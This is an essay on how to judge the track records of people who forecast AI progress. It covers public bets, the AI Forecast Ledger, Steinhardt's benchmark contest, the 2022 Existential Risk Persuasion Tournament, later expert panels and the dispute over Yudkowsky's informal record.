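The accusation doesn't follow from the refusal. At even odds, Alexander should have accepted only if he thought it more likely than not that at least one condition would fail within three years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes him as giving a 25% chance to AI that could do 90% of knowledge work by 2027. Someone with that forecast could easily put the chance of such disruption by early 2029 below 50%, especially since companies take time to adopt new technology. deBoer could have tested him better by offering him 3 to 1 odds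 or asking for his probability.

The length of the bet matters as much as the odds. Kling expects deBoer to win over three years but thinks many or all of deBoer's limits will be broken within six or eight, which would prove skepticism wrong. Kling could therefore bet on deBoer for 2029 and against him for 2036 without contradicting himself. If Alexander and deBoer had each published a probability for both dates, readers could have scored four forecasts without the two men having to agree on a bet.

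## Judging someone else's record

Most people who hear a forecast about AI have no forecast of their own to set against it. They hear that somebody saw ChatGPT coming, or has been wrong for twenty years, and have to decide how far to trust that person about something that hasn't happened yet. Few of the records they meet satisfy Jotto999's four requirements, so they need a way to examine imperfect ones. An outsider should:

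1. Choose a fixed source, such as everything the person published in two particular years, and list every forecast in it before checking which came true.
2. Write down the probability the person gave at the time, and leave a blank if there was none.
3. Work out how a forecast of no change and a continued trend would have done on the same questions, and look for other people who answered them at about the same time.
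4. Estimate how much of the person's lead over others could be luck.
5. Compare the scored questions with the question on which people now trust the forecaster.
6. Find out who graded the forecasts and whether the forecaster had inside information.

Inside information is easy to overlook. A participant in two of the contests described below knew GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, many months before the public did. The participant chose not to forecast that benchmark, but a less scrupulous person could have used the score to build an excellent record.

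### When only the loudest claims count

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public website meant to do some of this work, with each verdict linked to dated evidence. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 forecasts. Five had settled, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

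One hit in five is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems because, by its own description, the site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions often become loud because they are extreme. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 40 events a 90% chance and ten others a 10% chance, about 37 of the 50 will happen. But if journalists report only the predictions about the ten unlikely events and leave out the probabilities, a tracker that relies on the press will show about one hit in ten.

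The site's only hit credits Yudkowsky with predicting an AI gold medal at the Olympiad, without mentioning that he gave it a 16% probability. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He deserves credit because his probability was higher than Christiano's 8%, but a tally of hits and misses can't record that difference.

Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans. The site has two AI models check its verdicts blind, which may catch careless grading but doesn't help if the criterion measures something other than the claim.

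Five results would be too few to estimate a forecaster's accuracy well even if someone had drawn them at random, since one hit in five is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. All five deadlines have passed, though, which avoids a bias toward hits. Before 2029, a claim that something will happen by then can only be resolved as a hit, so a tracker that mixes such claims with expired ones will make forecasters look better than they are.

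One person who wants to build a larger tracker suggests collecting predictions from interviews, posts and podcasts, starting with the most important predictions by the most important people. The tracker would include people who never agreed to be scored, so it would cover influential speakers who avoid forecasting sites. But somebody would have to decide which predictions are important, and it is hard to do that without already knowing how they turned out. It would be safer to choose the sources first, for example every interview a company head gave in 2025, and then record every dated claim in them.

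People who grade their own forecasts also choose when to do it. *Hurtling through 2026* scores its author's forecasts for the year five months early, after a run of news about AI proving theorems seemed to have refuted one of them. On inspection, that case was less clear than the author had assumed. The author is honest about the misses, but a review prompted by a surprise is likely to find more surprises than one done on a fixed date.

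### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organized one of the first careful comparisons of people who forecast AI progress. In August 2021 his group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to predict the best scores AI would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark, or roughly $20 per person for each yearly question.

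In the first year, the forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, the set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1% against a result of 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Their forecast for video recognition was much closer, at 73.0% against a result of 75.3%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4% against a result of 66.6%.

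Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough, given the small prizes and an interface that limited how much uncertainty they could express. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict MATH scores for 2026. The 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

The forecasters missed by so much on MATH largely because of timing. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecasters would have understood AI no better, but a reader who saw only their error would have concluded that they overestimated progress rather than underestimated it.

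Steinhardt thought the contestants had still done better than he or most AI researchers would have. He couldn't check this, because he hadn't recorded his own forecast and knew other researchers' opinions only from casual conversation. So in July 2022 he published his own forecasts. A year later the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again missed on MMLU, even though they had an extra month and he had said publicly that their median of 72.5% seemed too low.

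He also reconsidered his low opinion of experts. AI experts in a separate tournament had recorded forecasts much like his, and he ranked them above the superforecasters. He suspected that experts think harder when they must write down numbers and have some incentive to be right, though the experts who volunteer may also be unusually good. His first ranking had relied on remarks in hallways, and its reversal suggests that casual remarks can be misleading evidence of someone's foresight.

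Steinhardt then graded his reasons, which few forecasters do. He had listed in advance what might raise the MATH score and by how much. Most of the causes he named did contribute, but he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger. He also hadn't considered that the next model to set a record might be worse in some ways than the last one. Grading the reasons tests a forecaster's view more directly than scoring the forecast does, because two mistakes can cancel out and produce the right number.

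### The tournament of 2022

The experts in Steinhardt's comparison had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

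Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened, and the last column converts these probabilities into bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Bits in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
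| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

The total is 6 bits, or about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent, since better language models raised all four results. Few experts also answered some of the questions. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, only five AI experts answered one of the main questions about artificial general intelligence and only nine answered another. The median of such a small group can change a lot depending on who answers. The median forecast of five AI experts was a 25% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median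 was 5%.

The Olympiad result also shows how much a record depends on whom the forecaster is compared with. Christiano's 8% lost him one bit against Yudkowsky but gained him 1.8 bits against the superforecasters' 2.3%, even though the superforecasters had seen several more months of news, including the jump on MATH. Christiano was too skeptical about AI and mathematics, as the bet alone would suggest, but most of the superforecasters were more skeptical than he was.

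The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the generalists in both fields. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field and turned out to be right because AI progressed quickly.

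Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the median weakly better than forecasting no change but still no better than extending the trend.

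Simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who scored well on these questions may therefore have shown little more than a sensible reluctance to expect change. The result doesn't mean that extending a trend is the best way to forecast everything, or that skilled forecasters are useless.

### Newer comparisons

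No-change forecasts do much worse on questions about fast-moving benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The starting figures here include results announced in the survey's first weeks.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
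|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

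The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change on every row, usually by a wide margin, but on revenue it was still too low by almost half. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, and tripling that, the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

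The respondents did less well on questions about AI's dangers. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove anything, but a reader who had seen only the respondents' benchmark forecasts would have expected better.

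Luck also strongly affects the ranking, because there were 421 entrants. If that many people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 13 would get all five right. Ajeya Cotra finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, finished 14th. Both had reputations before the survey, so luck is a less likely explanation for their results than for a stranger's.

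The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the survey results appeared, an OpenAI model had reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

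The forecast was too low, because the question can no longer resolve below 33%. It is less clear how much this reveals about the experts. A commenter pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A result of five in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run can raise the result. An expert could have judged AI's programming ability fairly well and still forgotten to allow for this.

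A second benchmark provides similar evidence. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

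An outsider can sometimes find a weakness in such forecasts before they resolve. The median expert expected the task length to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, which is one doubling about every seven months. The median expert forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that progress will slow to about one doubling every three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect an abrupt slowdown, but many probably answered each question without checking it against the other. The superforecasters said 3.5 hours and 2028, which are more consistent with each other.

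Those answers also make it risky to rely on an old verdict, such as the view that superforecasters are slow to appreciate AI. In 2022 they expected less from AI than the experts did. By 2026 they expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner, and their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050.

The AGI question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This wording makes a vague question scorable, but the answers then mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the other panelists. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected to another of the panel's questions for a similar reason, and suspected that respondents had overlooked the difference between predicting AI progress and predicting the panel's opinion. titotal recommends also asking about progress directly. The institute corrected how it described the results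 but said its main findings stood.

### Whether accuracy goes with a view of the long run

Many people would like to use near-term scores to decide whom to believe about catastrophe. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both near-term events and long-run risks, so the two can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

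The survey about 2025 gave a similar result for timelines. Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, whose slight lead was not statistically significant. A plausible reason, given by Epoch AI, is that people may expect AGI late either because they think benchmarks will improve slowly or because they think high scores will mean less than others suppose. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree largely about what high scores will mean, so next year's scores can't easily show which of them is right. The institute's adversarial collaboration found much the same about the worried and the skeptical.

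Luck could also hide a real connection. Suppose forecasters' true skill, measured as an average Brier score, varies with a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck moves the score on any one question by 0.25. Over *n* questions, the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill is

0.03² / (0.03² + 0.25²/*n*).

With 38 questions this is about 35%, so a reader should expect most of any lead to disappear. Someone who scored 0.06 better than average on those questions would be expected to score only about 0.02 better on the next set.

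The same noise also weakens correlations. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a real one between about −0.15 and 0.15. If only 35% of the variation in scores comes from skill, the correlation between true skill and views about risk could be as large as 0.25 in either direction. So the tournament rules out a strong link, in which nearly all the good forecasters agree about the danger, but not a modest one.

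The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 3.2 bits, and a no would favor the superforecasters by only 0.12. The institute has also said it looks forward to finding the panelists who forecast programming benchmarks best and seeing what they believe about other topics. That seems worth doing, but the institute's results so far are a reason to expect little from it.

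Skill may not transfer fully even between kinds of near-term questions. In 2023, Open Philanthropy examined Metaculus forecasts about AI and found an average log score of 0.70, where random guessing scores zero. The average for all of the site's settled questions about quantities was 2.17. The lower score may only mean that AI questions are harder. Either way, anyone who trusts Metaculus about AI because of its overall record is relying mostly on forecasts about other subjects.

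### The dispute over informal records

Some of the most influential people in the field have hardly any scored forecasts, so arguments about their foresight rely on old essays and debates. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it far outpaced the rest of the world. Yudkowsky later claimed that events had supported his side more than Hanson's. Christiano reviewed the debate and agreed that parts of Hanson's case looked bad in hindsight, but he also found several statements by Yudkowsky that seemed quite wrong. Jotto999 thought Yudkowsky might well have done better overall, but complained that nobody could settle the question because neither man had said anything that could be scored.

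In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a critical review of Yudkowsky's record. For example, he noted that Yudkowsky, in his late teens and early twenties, had thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that the record was at best fairly mixed and that it suggested a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

He had called his examples cherry-picked, and afterwards explained that he had read a lot of old material a few years earlier, formed a poor impression, and used the cases that first came to mind. He decided against claiming that they were representative because checking would have taken too long, and later said he should have disclosed all this in the review. Readers who know the list is one-sided can still make some use of it, but not to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

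Critics replied that anyone could compile a similar list about any prolific thinker. One argued that people with clean records have usually avoided making large claims, and that a mixed record comes with being early to an important subject. Garfinkel answered that this confused two judgments, since a person can be an excellent source of ideas and still give probabilities that nobody should adopt. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be too attached to it. This distinction seems right to me, and it matters because a government would act differently if the chance of catastrophe were 5% than if it were 99%.

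Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky's defenders to name one failed prediction he had admitted. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, quoted him saying that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. The commenter withdrew the accusation. The admission is to Yudkowsky's credit, but it fits badly with his 2021 remark that the people AlphaGo catches flatfooted are those who think like Christiano.

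Bensinger mainly objected to a double standard. Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky couldn't claim a good track record without scored forecasts, and had then shared a review in which Garfinkel used equally informal evidence to suggest a bad one. Jotto999 replied that if someone without scores claims to have anticipated events well, it is fair to point to things they said that look wrong, since otherwise no pundit could ever be questioned. That defense is valid only in part, because a few bad misses are enough to rebut a claim to have been reliably right but don't show that the person forecasts worse than others.

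Bensinger also rejected the idea that only scored forecasts count. He pointed out that people judging the chemist Linus Pauling would consider both his discoveries and his poor arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, although neither is a probability forecast. He guessed that if each influential person had made a hundred forecasts of narrow AI benchmarks over the previous decade, those forecasts would supply perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about AGI.

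He allowed one exception, for somebody who predicted progress in machine learning extremely well for years. He and Yudkowsky believe this progress is very hard to predict in detail, so such a record would change his mind about a lot.

The tournament's near-zero correlations give Bensinger's low figure some support, at least for beliefs about long-run risk. They don't support putting the other 90% or more of the weight on informal evidence. Nobody has shown that people who wrote impressive essays or did well in old debates have more accurate beliefs about AGI either, and readers disagree about who won those debates. A fairer method would be to take one complete text, such as the 2008 exchange, extract every claim about the future from both sides, remove the names, and have people who don't know the authors grade the claims. The result would still be rough, but neither side would have chosen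 the examples.

### Spending a reputation

Someone could also use a good record to mislead. The person who proposed the larger tracker worried that a forecaster might forecast honestly for years, become widely trusted, and then make a false forecast when it would do the most damage.

Average scores do little to deter a forecaster from lying on one important question. Suppose a forecaster with 99 honest forecasts believes that an event has a 20% chance, but says 90% to influence a decision. The lie worsens the expected Brier score on that question by 0.49, but the average over all 100 by only about 0.005. It worsens the expected log score by about 2 bits, or 0.02 per question. A forecaster who was comfortably ahead would probably stay ahead, because a question that decides national policy gets the same weight as one about next month's oil price. An honest forecaster can accidentally do similar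 harm by speaking with the same confidence about a subject on which they have never been tested.

The person who raised the worry thought the risk was manageable as long as people don't concentrate their trust in a few names. If an official takes the median of nine forecasts, one dishonest forecaster can shift it only as far as the next-closest forecast. That protection fails if the dishonest forecaster is famous and the other eight copy them. Under the proposal, trackers would therefore record the forecast each person reaches by their own reasoning, before they adjust it toward people with better records. For an important decision, the official should also ask for the forecaster's reasons and check some of them, because a past score can't show that today's forecast is sincere.

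### Whether records and bets change minds

There is some evidence that a record can influence forecasts on the same subject. One participant in the 2022 tournament warned against underestimating progress again, because the first-year forecasts for MATH in Steinhardt's contest had been too low. Hadshar quotes a team that thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Metaculus because of its good record. But the deference was modest. When the tournament ended, Metaculus's median dates for two definitions of AGI were 2028 and 2040, while the superforecasters' median for a roughly similar system was 2060.

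Steinhardt changed his mind before any result came in. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters predicted that AI would score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he wrote that this was a big update for him. After the forecasts proved too low, one reader said that seeing so many capable forecasters underestimate AI had worried them more than anything else they had read on the forum that year, though they admitted that this might not be a good reason.

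Bets seem to persuade fewer people. One skeptic objected that offering to bet wins attention and status in communities that admire betting, so it reveals little about what the bettor knows. The skeptic would be more impressed by someone who had made a lot of money from repeated anonymous bets on AI. This objection is more convincing for a $500 wager between bloggers than for Andrew Ho's $200,000 bet.

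People can also discount a result before it happens. The proposer of another public bet on an Olympiad gold, arranged on Twitter, hoped skeptics would commit to their views early, then be surprised and change them. Several commenters answered that AI might well master mathematics without being capable of much else, because a computer can check proofs and a system can practice against the checker. When AI won gold, those commenters had no reason to reconsider, and nobody could accuse them of inventing the excuse afterwards.

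Even people who follow AI closely have been slow to change their larger beliefs about it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the risk of extinction after months of argument. In 2025 and again nine months later, the expert panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose a little, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. They had seen a great deal of AI progress in between, so the change can't be attributed to anyone's forecasting record.

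Reputation can evidently sway people even without scores. Garfinkel wrote his review partly because a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which treated humanity's death as nearly certain, had drawn a huge reaction while offering few new arguments. He doubted that the same post would have had nearly as much effect under another name. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning readers to see the same forecast with no name, a famous name, or a full scored record, and asking them for their own probabilities before and after.
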